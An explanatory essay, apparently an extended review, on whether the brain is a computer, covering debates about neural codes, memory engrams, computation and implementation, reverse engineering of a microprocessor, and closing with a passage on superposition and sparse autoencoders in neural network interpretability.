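The experimenter also knows things that the brain does not. A cell in the visual cortex may fire faster for upright lines than for tilted ones, but also faster for bright lines than for faint ones. An experimenter who shows only bright lines can infer the tilt from the firing rate. The animal can't assume that the lines are bright, so the same rate could mean a faint upright line or a bright tilted one. Combining many cells that respond differently to tilt and brightness can partly resolve this ambiguity. The readout from monkeys' temporal cortex worked across changes of position and size that would have made a single cell's response ambiguous.

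Brette thinks that populations of neurons don't solve a deeper problem. A code needs a reader that already knows what it stands for, he argues, and if that reader is another part of the brain, one has to explain how that part knows. But a computer's processor reads a byte as an instruction without knowing anything, because it is built so that the byte has a certain effect. A neuron can be a reader in the same limited sense if its synapses make it respond to one pattern and not to another. Evolution and learning then have to shape the neuron as engineers design the processor. How they do so is a fair question, but there is no endless series of readers.

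His best example concerns hearing. Animals locate high-pitched sounds partly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. For decades, researchers thought that certain brainstem cells encoded this difference in their firing rates, because the rates varied with it in the right way. In 2018, Tom Franken and colleagues found that earlier researchers had mostly been recording from the wrong cells. The cells that do send signals on to other areas fire only briefly when a sound starts. The loudness difference could be decoded from the first group, but the rest of the brain was not getting it from there. Better recordings corrected the mistake, and researchers kept looking for codes afterwards, so the case supports caution more than giving up the idea of neural codes.

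Brette does not deny that animals represent things. He points out that a cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and turn its eyes to where the click came from after the sound has gone. He objects to the step from such behaviour to the claim that certain neurons encode the click's position. A survey by the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery suggests that many researchers have not thought this step through. About 800 philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists responded, as Favela and Machery explain in Middlebrooks (2025), a podcast discussion headed *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* Most were hesitant about whether activity that varied with a stimulus represented it, and neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that brain activity could misrepresent anything. Favela and Machery concluded that neuroscientists were not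 distinguishing between a sign of something, as smoke is of fire, and a representation that can be wrong, such as a map of a city.

A representation has to guide what a system does, so a correlation is not enough to establish one. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) likewise holds that establishing a neural code requires showing that it affects what the animal perceives. Researchers can test this by changing the neural activity and seeing whether the animal behaves as the supposed content predicts.

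Several of Brette's critics cited such experiments. Stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds, and stimulating the visual cortex biases what they see. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues ran a more specific test. They trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at a certain spot. They then identified the place cells for that spot and used light to activate a handful of them while the mouse was elsewhere. The mice licked as if they had reached the reward. When the researchers activated cells for the start of the corridor, the mice tended to run past the reward.

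In response to this sort of evidence, Brette says nobody disputes that neural activity has effects. He compares the brain to an office car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. An experiment would show that arriving early causes people to find a space, and the boss might conclude that everybody should arrive earlier. That would help nobody, because there would still be only ten spaces. Brette thinks studying single causes in this way misses how the whole system works. Middlebrooks (2026), introducing an interview about Brette's new book *The Brain, In Theory*, reports that Brette now extends the criticism to computation and prediction.

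The car park example is a good warning against building a theory of the brain from isolated links, but it is a weaker objection to the mouse experiment, which was not meant to explain the whole system. The researchers used what the cells stood for to predict that the mice would lick in one case and overrun in the other, and the mice did. At least for these cells, the mice used the content that the researchers decoded.

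### Switching a memory on

Researchers have also activated the cells of a particular memory. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used mice with a genetic alteration that made recently active cells in part of the hippocampus produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocked this tagging, so the researchers could choose when it happened. They withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and then put them back on the drug. Later, in a box where they had never been shocked, the mice behaved normally until light from an optical fibre activated the tagged cells. Then they froze, as frightened mice do. Light did not have this effect on mice whose cells had been tagged in a box without shocks.

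A year later the group created a false memory in mice. They tagged the cells that were active while the mice explored box A, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in box B. When the mice returned to box A, they froze, although they had never been shocked there.

These experiments show that activating a small set of cells can be enough to bring back a memory, and that the cells tagged in box A carried something specific to box A. They don't show that the memory is inside those cells, because the cells may work mainly by setting off activity elsewhere, as Hopfield's network completes a pattern from a fragment. Freezing is also too crude a measure to show how much of the box the mouse remembers.

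In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues shocked mice in the box and, just afterwards, gave them a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. This normally causes amnesia, and the next day the mice did not freeze in the box. But they did freeze when light activated the tagged cells. Those cells lacked the strengthened synapses that usually follow learning, though they were still connected to tagged cells in other brain areas. Ryan and colleagues suggested that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses make it easier to retrieve.

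In 2025 Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues used electron microscopes to examine the connections of tagged cells in mice a week after learning. More of the cells' output terminals contacted several other cells at once, although the number of terminals had not increased. The extra contacts did not favour cells that had been active during the same experience, contrary to the simplest form of Hebb's idea. Memories may therefore depend on changes in connections that do not follow the storage rule of a Hopfield network.

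### Gallistel on stored numbers

The psychologist Randy Gallistel doubts that connections are the right place to look for memory. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam Philip King argue that animals remember quantities and calculate with them, and that this requires a store from which the brain can read the quantities back, as a computer reads a number from its memory. For example, if a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone by a third of a second, an animal learns to blink at about the right moment, so something in the animal has to preserve the interval.

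Gallistel argues that the strength of a synapse can't store the time between two events, because it also depends on how often they have occurred together. Many different histories could leave a synapse at the same strength, so nothing could recover the interval from it. He suggests that neurons may instead store numbers in molecules inside the cell, perhaps in something like RNA.

Some evidence supports his view. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained individual cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead to them. The cells learned to pause their firing for a time that matched the interval in training. The incoming signals had no time pattern that could explain the pause, and the cells still paused when the researchers blocked nearby cells that might have supplied one. The timing seems to come from inside the cell. But a chemical process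 whose speed the cell can adjust would have the same result, and such a process is more like an egg timer than a stored number.

One reply to Gallistel is that a set of weights can store a number even if no single weight can. In the eight-unit network, memory A is (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −). If + counts as 1 and − as 0, this is the byte 11110000, or 240, which could stand for an interval of 240 milliseconds. No weight contains that number, but the network produces all eight digits whenever it recalls A. Gallistel's argument about one synapse is sound, but it doesn't rule out storing a number across 28 of them. He could still fairly ask how a brain would write an interval into its synapses.

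Another reply is that brains can keep time without storing a number. Jing Wang, Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before responding. Cells in the frontal cortex went through much the same sequence of activity in both cases, but more slowly for the longer wait. The interval was reflected in the speed of the process, which makes it tacit in Dennett's sense. This works for producing an interval, but it is less clear how it would help an animal average or compare two intervals.

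Brette makes a more general criticism of Gallistel's account of navigation. To fly due south (180 degrees) when the sun is at 120 degrees, an insect has to keep the sun 60 degrees to its left. Gallistel concludes that its brain must subtract one angle from the other, and so must encode both. Brette replies that this evidence comes only from behaviour, so it shows that the insect acts as if it subtracted the angles but not what its neurons do.

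That is right but incomplete. A calculator's circuit can add without looking up a rule for addition, but it still needs the two numbers. An insect that combines a direction it learned yesterday with the present position of the sun must have kept some trace of the direction, in a form that can affect the result. Researchers don't yet know whether the trace is a molecule, a set of synapses or something else. Nobody has found a molecule in a neuron that encodes a number, or the machinery that would read it. If Gallistel is right, brains are more like conventional computers than P2 allows, and a map of their connections would leave out something important.

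### How sparse and distributed codes may work together

Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that concept cells in the hippocampus and nearby areas hold only a rough outline of an experience, such as who was there and where it happened. They suggest that these cells act as pointers to distributed patterns in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which hold the sights and sounds. Rey, Gori and colleagues reach a similar view in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, based on the finding that cells in this region carry little sensory detail. The comparison with a computer's pointers is loose, since a concept cell contains no address and is linked to those patterns through its connections.

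The patient H.M. fits this picture fairly well. After surgeons removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his general knowledge was largely intact. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it was or who came. He could still learn some skills. With practice he became better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having done it before. The skill was presumably in his brain's connections, in a form that guided his hand but that he could not recall as an event.

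P2 is therefore about half right. When a person is not thinking of Jennifer Aniston, their knowledge of her is probably stored mostly in connections that also store much else, and it has no token of its own unless Gallistel's molecules exist. Skills are probably mostly tacit. But when the person thinks of her, a small set of cells fires that does not fire when they think of most other people. Specific cells likewise fire for a rat's position and a monkey's view of an object. C1, the conclusion that the brain is not a computer, depends on reading P2 as the strong claim that brains hold nothing explicitly, and that claim is false.

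## Computation and programs, and whether the brain is a computer

C1, the conclusion that the brain is not a computer, could still be true even though brains hold some things explicitly. Several critics reach it by arguments that have little to do with storage. Whether C1 is true depends largely on what they mean by "computer", which people use in at least three ways.

### Three senses of the word

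In everyday use, the word "computer" means a device that people can program. The same laptop can play chess or do the accounts, depending on its instructions. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, argues that computer scientists also use the word in this sense.

In a broader sense, a computer is anything that carries out computations. Before electronic machines replaced them, the people who worked as computers, mostly women, used adding machines and slide rules. A slide rule multiplies two numbers by adding two lengths. Like a pocket calculator, it computes without being programmable.

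The third sense comes from mathematics. A function is computable if some finite recipe, followed mechanically, always produces its value. Long division, for example, is a recipe for dividing one whole number by another. In 1936 Alan Turing described one abstract machine that could follow every such recipe, given enough time and tape to write on. A computer in this universal sense is a physical system that could in principle compute every computable function. A laptop qualifies if we ignore the limits on its time and memory. A thrown ball doesn't qualify, because it follows a curve that somebody could calculate but can't be used to compute every other computable function.

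The neuroscientist Blake Richards and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap adopted the universal sense in 2022 and concluded that brains are literally computers. They added that brains are not much like computers if "computer" means a machine that runs a program one step at a time. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Richards and Lillicrap called the debate useless because it was only about semantics.

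The universal sense is hard to apply because it depends on what a brain "could" do. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, very slowly, but a cat could not. One argument for including cats is that networks of simple on-off neurons can perform any logical operation if somebody chooses the right connections, as McCulloch and Pitts showed. Brette replies that a large enough pile of electronic components could also compute anything if somebody wired it up, yet the pile is not a computer. This seems right. Someone would have to rewire the cat's brain, so the universal sense clearly covers only people who can follow written instructions.

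| System | Can a user program it? | Does it compute? | Could it compute everything computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pocket calculator | No | Yes | No |
| Person with pencil and paper | Yes, with written instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | No | Disputed | Not without rewiring |
| Thrown ball | No | On most accounts, no | No |

Richards and Lillicrap are right that people who disagree about whether the brain is a computer often just mean different things by "computer". But choosing a definition does not settle whether a cat's brain computes. That depends on what happens in that brain, and on whether there is an objective fact about which physical systems compute.

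### Searle on symbols and observers

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that there is no such fact. His argument has two premises, and two conclusions follow from them:

- Computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
- No physical property makes something a symbol. A state is a symbol only if somebody uses it or treats it as one.
- So whether a system computes depends on an observer.
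- So nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, in the way that people discovered that the heart pumps blood.

Searle thought that asking whether the brain is a computer was as ill-defined as asking whether it is an abacus or a book, so he did not conclude that the brain isn't a computer. He also thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather, so he rejected C3, the conclusion that nobody can simulate the brain.

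If computing depends only on how somebody labels physical states, anything can compute. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the steps of the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed version of this idea in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains and criticises. For example, a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can call its conditions in those seven minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does.

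Chalmers replies that a system in state A must always go on to state B, however it got to A, and not just once. The rock fails this test because a passing lorry could have shaken it into some other condition at 12:03. The system must also be such that it would have followed the program's other rules if they had applied. A calculator that has just added 2 and 2 would have shown 5 if the user had typed 2 and 3, but nothing about the rock corresponds to typing a 3.

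These conditions are too weak for machines that take no input. Chalmers admits that a rock would satisfy them if it contained a reliable clock and something like a dial that stays where someone sets it. His fuller account, in *On implementing a computation* (1994), uses abstract machines whose states have several parts, like the bits of a memory. A physical system implements such a machine only if its parts affect one another in the same pattern as the machine's parts do.

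Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers that any open system still reproduces the trace of a single run of a program. But a film of somebody adding 2 and 2 on a calculator also shows the right digits in the right order, and nobody could use it to add 2 and 3. To know how a system works, we need to know what it would do in other circumstances, so it seems reasonable to make this part of what computing means.

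Searle expected somebody to find a definition that excluded the wall. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because even in a well-behaved machine an observer has to decide what counts as a 0 or a 1. He was partly right, because a circuit's physics does not determine which label to use. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the circuit performs "and". If high counts as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit performs "or".

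But the labels don't change what the circuit does. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, and no relabelling of its wires will make it detect whether its inputs differ. Chalmers's account requires this causal structure, and a neuroscientist can discover it. Whether we then describe a neuron as performing "and" or "or" matters much less.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a different reply, treating a computing system as a mechanism whose parts each have a function. He explains what the system can do by how its parts and their functions are organized. The molecules in a wall do not have the function of processing anything. A heart has the function of pumping blood whether or not anyone interprets it that way, and parts of a nervous system could have the function of processing signals in the same sense. Searle could insist that functions also depend on observers, but then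 he could no longer contrast the brain's computing with the heart's pumping.

Searle also argued that programs cannot explain how a brain works, because 0s and 1s have no effects beyond those of the physical states that carry them. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but typewriters don't work by running word processors. A physicist can calculate how far a nail will go into a board without the nail doing any calculation. These are good warnings against assuming that a brain works like a program that imitates its behaviour. To show that it does, researchers must find the parts of the brain that correspond to the parts of the computation.

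### Brette on programs and users

Brette's argument begins from the everyday sense of "computer":

- A computer is something that a user can program, by giving it instructions that make it behave in a chosen way.
- Nobody programs a brain.
- So the brain is not literally a computer.

Brette considers several candidates for the brain's programmer. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed the brain was literally a computer, and Brette explains that Penfield was a dualist, who thought the mind was separate from the brain and programmed it. Few neuroscientists now accept this view. Evolution does not program brains either, because natural selection works on random changes and has no goal. The genome also contains no list of synaptic strengths for evolution to edit. A brain changes itself as it learns, but these changes follow its own processes, and a cat, for example, cannot program itself to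 play chess.

*‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), from Brette's new book, also argues that synaptic strengths are variables of the brain rather than a program. They change as the brain works, just as neural activity does, and there is no user who sets them. In a neural network model, the weights look like a program because modellers usually distinguish between the weights, which they can set, and the activity of the units, which changes as the model runs. Brette objects that this distinction belongs to the modeller.

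A pocket calculator is not a computer by Brette's definition, because its makers fixed its circuits at the factory and its user can type in numbers but can't give it a new kind of task. This use of the word is reasonable, and Piccinini also distinguishes calculators from computers in *What Exactly Is a Computer?*. But the calculator still computes sums, so the brain may compute even if nobody programs it. Brette recognises this, and says it is why discussions usually focus on whether the brain computes.

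A neural network that reads handwritten postcodes is a better test of the argument about synapses. During training, its weights change by a fixed rule and nobody chooses their individual values, so they are variables of the training system, much as synaptic strengths are variables of the brain. After training, engineers may freeze the weights and build them into a chip so that users can't change them. The network computes in both stages, and Brette himself classifies such networks as algorithmic.

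A changing variable can also be part of a program. On the machine that Burks and colleagues planned in 1946, a program could alter its own instructions as it ran, so the instructions a user had set were also variables of the running system. Brette's argument therefore depends on the claim that the brain has no user, and the fact that synapses change adds little to it.

It is less clear that people have no users. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person might literally be a computer in a trivial sense, since they can carry out a list of instructions. In his later book, he says that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer, because they are not programmable. Yet he describes a programmable system as one to which a user can give instructions so that it behaves in a certain way, and someone who follows a knitting pattern seems to fit. He could reply that the knitter chooses to follow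 the pattern and may stop at any time. But a person who can refuse instructions can still follow them, so his earlier view is more convincing.

Brette also makes a more general argument against the claim that brains compute. A computer can calculate the planets' positions from the laws they obey, but the solar system does not run an algorithm, meaning a series of elementary steps. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. A computer solves them in many small steps, but the voltage itself does not change by those steps. Brette argues that if a neuroscientist says the brain "computes" the position of a sound and means only that animals can tell where sounds come from, the word adds nothing.

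### Parallel and analog computers

Some of the best-known arguments that brains don't compute are much weaker than Brette's. One is that brains do many things at once, while computers do one thing at a time. Marcus calls this out of date. Even early desktop computers had a separate hard drive controller that worked at the same time as the main processor, and computers have become more parallel since. The graphics processors that run today's neural networks do thousands of calculations at once.

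Another argument against calling the brain a computer is that brains are analog and computers are digital. Marcus replies that computers, like watches, can be either. Most early computers were analog, and many digital switches have analog parts. He adds that nobody really knows whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture. With two colleagues, he suggested comparing the brain to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can configure separately. One block might do arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. He hoped that neuroscientists would look for similar building blocks in the brain, though he did not think the brain was literally such a chip.

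These replies remove two objections but do not show that the brain computes. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, proposes a criterion that the brain could fail to meet. A system computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and that responds to and changes only the physical property that does the representing.

A digital computer represents the number 86 as a row of high and low voltages, while an analog one could represent it as 86 volts at a single point. In both, changing the voltages in a suitable way is computing, but painting the wires red is not. Similarly, rubbing out the top half of "86" on a blackboard leaves something like "00", but it isn't arithmetic.

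Maley thinks the brain passes this test and is probably an analog computer. His example is a moth escaping from a bat. Cells in the moth's ear fire faster as the bat's calls get louder, so one quantity, the rate of firing, represents another, the loudness of the calls. The moth turns away from the sound when the rate is low, and flies erratically or folds its wings and drops when the rate is high.

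It is debatable whether the moth's firing rate represents anything. It passes on the effect of the sound much as the firing pin in Ramsey's example passes on the effect of pulling a trigger. Place cells in mice would be a better example, because researchers who activated them could make the mice act as if they were somewhere else. The test is still useful because it does not require a computer to be programmable or universal, and it excludes much of what neurons do, such as keeping themselves alive.

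Philosophers who agree that brains compute still disagree about what computing is and what kind of computing brains do. In Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computation does not have to involve representations. Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that this account fails. Piccinini says in *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* that neural computation is generally a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog.

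### Circuits that do calculus

The best evidence that brains compute comes from particular circuits. *Is the Brain a Computer?*, by the neuroscientist Michael Halassa, describes several. Many cells in the retina are excited by light at the centre of a small area and inhibited by light around that centre. Suppose the brightness along a line is 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, and each cell takes the brightness at its own position and subtracts the average brightness at the two neighbouring positions. The result is 0 where the light is even, −2 on the darker side of the edge and +2 on the brighter side, so the circuit responds only to the edge. Halassa calls this differentiation, because the output depends on how brightness changes from place to place.

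Another circuit does the reverse, which is integration. The signal that moves the eyes specifies their velocity, but the muscles need a position signal to hold the eyes still afterwards. Cells in the brainstem produce it by adding up the velocity over time. A single neuron would do this badly because its charge leaks away. If the velocity signal over five moments is 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the neuron loses half its charge between moments, its total will be 2, 3, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625, and the eyes will drift back. But the cells in this circuit excite one another. If this excitation exactly replaces what leaks away, the total will be 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, and the eyes will stay where they are. Engineers built analog computers from electrical circuits that integrate voltages in a similar way.

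Halassa's most detailed example is a circuit that helps a fly navigate. In a crosswind, a fly may face one way and travel another. To work out its direction of travel relative to the world, its brain has to combine the direction it is facing with its direction of travel relative to its body. One can do this on paper by drawing arrows end to end.

In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed that the fly's brain adds arrows too. In each of four groups of cells, a wave of activity spans a row of columns. The wave's height represents an arrow's length, and the position of its peak represents the arrow's direction. Adding these waves is mathematically the same as adding the arrows, so another group of cells can find the fly's direction of travel by summing the four waves. The sum is correct only if the wiring puts each peak in the right position relative to the others. A model of the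 calculation predicted these positions, and a map of the fly's neurons and their connections, called a connectome, confirmed them.

This answers several of the objections. Brette complained that Gallistel had inferred an insect's calculations from its behaviour alone, but here the researchers recorded the sum's inputs and output, then found the wiring that connects them. The fly also differs from Searle's nail, which has no part that corresponds to the density of the wood or the force of the hammer. And by describing the circuit as adding arrows, researchers learned something about its anatomy that they could check.

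Halassa defines computation broadly, as turning inputs into outputs by a rule. One of his readers asked whether the pancreas would then compute, since it releases insulin according to blood sugar. Halassa also requires the variables to represent something for the organism. As evidence that they do in the fly, he says that disrupting the circuit harms navigation but not other abilities, and that other circuits use the signal according to its content. The same reader pointed out that a power supply is also necessary for navigation but does not represent a direction. This is a fair objection to the evidence from disruption, but a power supply would not have peaks in the positions that adding arrows requires.

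### Proposed replacements for the metaphor

Kelty-Stephen and colleagues brought together eight groups of authors who want to replace the computer metaphor. One contributor, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, proposes that the brain is a control system. He accepts that brains process information, but compares this to saying that cars process energy, which is true but doesn't explain why a car has windscreen wipers. A car is for taking people from place to place, and a brain is for controlling behaviour so that the animal stays fed, warm and safe.

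Cisek uses this to explain findings that don't fit a simple sequence of perception, thought and action. Some cells in the brain's motor areas respond to a sight within 50 milliseconds, well before areas that help recognise it. Signals related to decisions appear almost everywhere researchers have looked, including areas only a few synapses from the muscles. These findings make more sense if the brain prepares several actions at once and lets them compete than if one part has to finish deciding before another can start to act.

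However, a control system can also be a computer, as an aircraft's autopilot is. But the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines controlled their speed without computing, at least in Brette's view. As the engine sped up, two spinning balls swung outwards and closed a valve. Cisek acknowledges that a control system is a special case of a system that turns inputs into outputs, but complains that the general description is too vague to guide research. That is a good reason for neuroscientists to study control, but it isn't evidence for C1.

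Two other groups start from physics. Damian Kelty-Stephen and Madhur Mangalam compare the brain to a cascade, in which small events can set off larger ones and large events affect small ones. Bursts of activity in networks of neurons do behave like this, and each tenfold increase in size makes them rarer by about the same factor. A cascade could help explain how a slight change in the situation can alter what a whole brain does. But earthquakes follow a similar pattern, so the comparison doesn't explain much about what is special about brains. Benjamin De Bari and James Dixon compare the brain to a whirlpool or other pattern that keeps its shape as long as energy flows through it. Such patterns form without a plan and, like brains but unlike most machines, can recover from small disturbances.

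Battaglia, in *Why the brain is not a computer*, emphasises that brains are alive and have a history. He draws on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who described a living thing as a system that maintains the conditions for its own existence, like a flame that could secure its own fuel and air. In this view, evolution produces many forms of life that work well enough rather than the best solution to a problem, and each step limits what can come next. This could explain why brains have features that an engineer would not choose. Battaglia wants neuroscientists to study natural behaviour, compare more species and consider the histories of individual animals. *Francesco Battaglia*, NIAS's description of his project, acknowledges that the computational approach has been very successful at producing descriptive knowledge.

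Battaglia also argues on political grounds that describing brains as computers makes it seem natural to replace skilled workers with machines. He notes that the economist Friedrich Hayek, a founder of neoliberalism, developed an early theory of the brain as a network that organises itself like a market. This might help explain why the metaphor is popular, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is inaccurate.

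Brette's alternative, like Battaglia's, treats the brain's parts as alive. In Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette*, a podcast interview, he discusses cognition as the collective behaviour of autonomous living cells rather than components. This fits the fact that neurons grow and maintain themselves. But living cells can still add waves of activity, as the fly's do. The alternatives mostly explain what brains are for and how they came to exist, and so far none explains a circuit in as much detail as the description of how the fly's brain adds arrows.

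### From storage to C1

Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam come closest to deriving C1 from the way brains hold information. They argue that computation requires each symbol to carry its own meaning, and that the meaning of brain activity depends too much on its context. They say that a neural network is no longer computing if its units each carry only part of a meaning.

The eight-unit network that stored memories A and B is a counterexample, since it recalled them by multiplying and adding. A laptop running the network would be a computer in all three senses of the word, and storing the memories inexplicitly would not make the laptop any less programmable or universal.

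Explicit storage also does not make something a computer. A printed telephone directory stores every number as a row of symbols at a known place, but it does not compute anything. C1 is true if "computer" means a device that people can program by loading software into it, because nobody can do that to a brain. It is probably false if the word covers anything that computes, because circuits like the fly's compute. Neither answer would change if the brain turned out to store all of its memories inexplicitly.

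## Reverse engineering, or reading what a network knows from its parts

C2 is the conclusion that nobody can read a brain's contents out of its structure. If brains were hard to read because they store information inexplicitly, a machine that stores its data in explicit bits should be easy to read. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip that engineers understand completely. The results looked much like findings about brains, but they explained very little about how the chip works.

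### The search for a Donkey Kong transistor

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing from one of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Their map is accurate enough that a simulation based on it can run video games. Jonas and Kording started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, and treated each game as a different behaviour of the same animal.

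An engineer would describe the chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on other parts, such as the arithmetic unit or the registers, which hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce anything like this description.

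They removed each transistor in turn, much as neurologists study what patients with brain damage can no longer do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining few hundred was necessary for only one or two games, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might mistakenly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

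No transistor is specific to one game. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 into an adder's leftmost column, which is worth 128. A game that adds 100 and 20 as it starts up does not need this transistor. A game that adds 100 and 50 does, because without the carry the answer is 22 instead of 150, and the game may crash. The transistor does the same small job in every program.

Recordings from single transistors were no more helpful. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as a cell in the visual cortex might. But the ones Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect the link arose because the game went through stages that differed both in brightness and in what the chip was doing.

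Averaging activity over regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, revealed rhythms that differed from region to region, but these were only by-products of the computation. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders to six patterns. Three of these closely matched the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip adds.

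All these methods look for parts whose activity is associated with a behaviour. The chip's parts perform small operations that every program uses. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their instructions, which the chip fetches from external memory, so even a perfect map of the transistors would contain nothing about either game. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but neuroscientists can seldom get a brain to do only one thing.

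*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out that an earlier team did reverse engineer the 6502 from its wiring, using finer-grained methods similar to those for mapping the connections in a brain. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests methods for judging whether one description of a system fits another, using descriptions of the chip as transistors, as logic gates worked out by hand, and as instructions. The people who worked out the gates knew what a gate was and what to look for. The chip was hard to read with methods that ignored this knowledge, even though its bits are explicit. Neuroscientists don't yet know what the brain's equivalent of a gate is, or whether it has one.

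### More features than units

Artificial neural networks resemble the brain described in P2 more closely, because they spread what they have learned over their weights. Researchers can read every weight exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and change a single number to see what happens. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network from its parts.

One early obstacle was that many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is something the network distinguishes, such as cats or legal language. Each feature has a direction, a particular mixture of activity across the units, and these directions overlap.

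Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cats, cars and violins. It represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (−0.6, 0.8) and a violin as (−0.6, −0.8). If an image contains several of these, the units take the sum of their pairs. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in the feature's pair, adds the results, and treats a negative total as 0. For an image of a car, the check for cars gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while the check for cats gives −0.6, which counts as 0.

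| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Check for cat | Check for car | Check for violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All three | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Unit 1 has the same value for cars as for violins, so its value alone can't distinguish them. But the two units together perfectly identify any feature that appears alone. When two features are present, the checks give weaker but still correct results, and when all three are present, the cat is not detected. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why this arrangement could be worthwhile, which is that each input typically contains only a few of the many features a network has learned. If cats, cars and violins each appeared independently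 in 1% of images, two or more would appear together in only about 3 images in 10,000.

These features have no units of their own, but the next layer can read each one with a weighted sum, so they are explicit by the test neuroscientists apply to groups of neurons. Researchers have difficulty reading them because nobody has a list of the directions that represent them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them. It converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activity from that list. It is trained to rebuild the activity accurately while keeping nearly all the numbers at 0. In the example, a successful autoencoder would turn (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1, 0), with the 1 in the place for cars. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that make its number large. Anthropic has trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million places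 for features.

The method doesn't determine how many features to look for. As Leo Gao of OpenAI has noted, a large enough autoencoder could give every example in its data its own feature, which would explain nothing. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. The right list has six features, but a larger autoencoder might list the nine combinations, such as "red circle", and hide how the network really works. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that automatic tests rated features from networks with random weights about as easy to interpret as features from trained ones, so a feature that is easy to name is not necessarily something the network learned.

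### Tacit know-how in a network

Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much of this research assumed, usually without saying so, that a network does everything by operating on directions, each with a meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Smith accepted that networks have many such features, but he doubted that they could describe a network completely, for a reason he took from Dennett's account of tacit representation.

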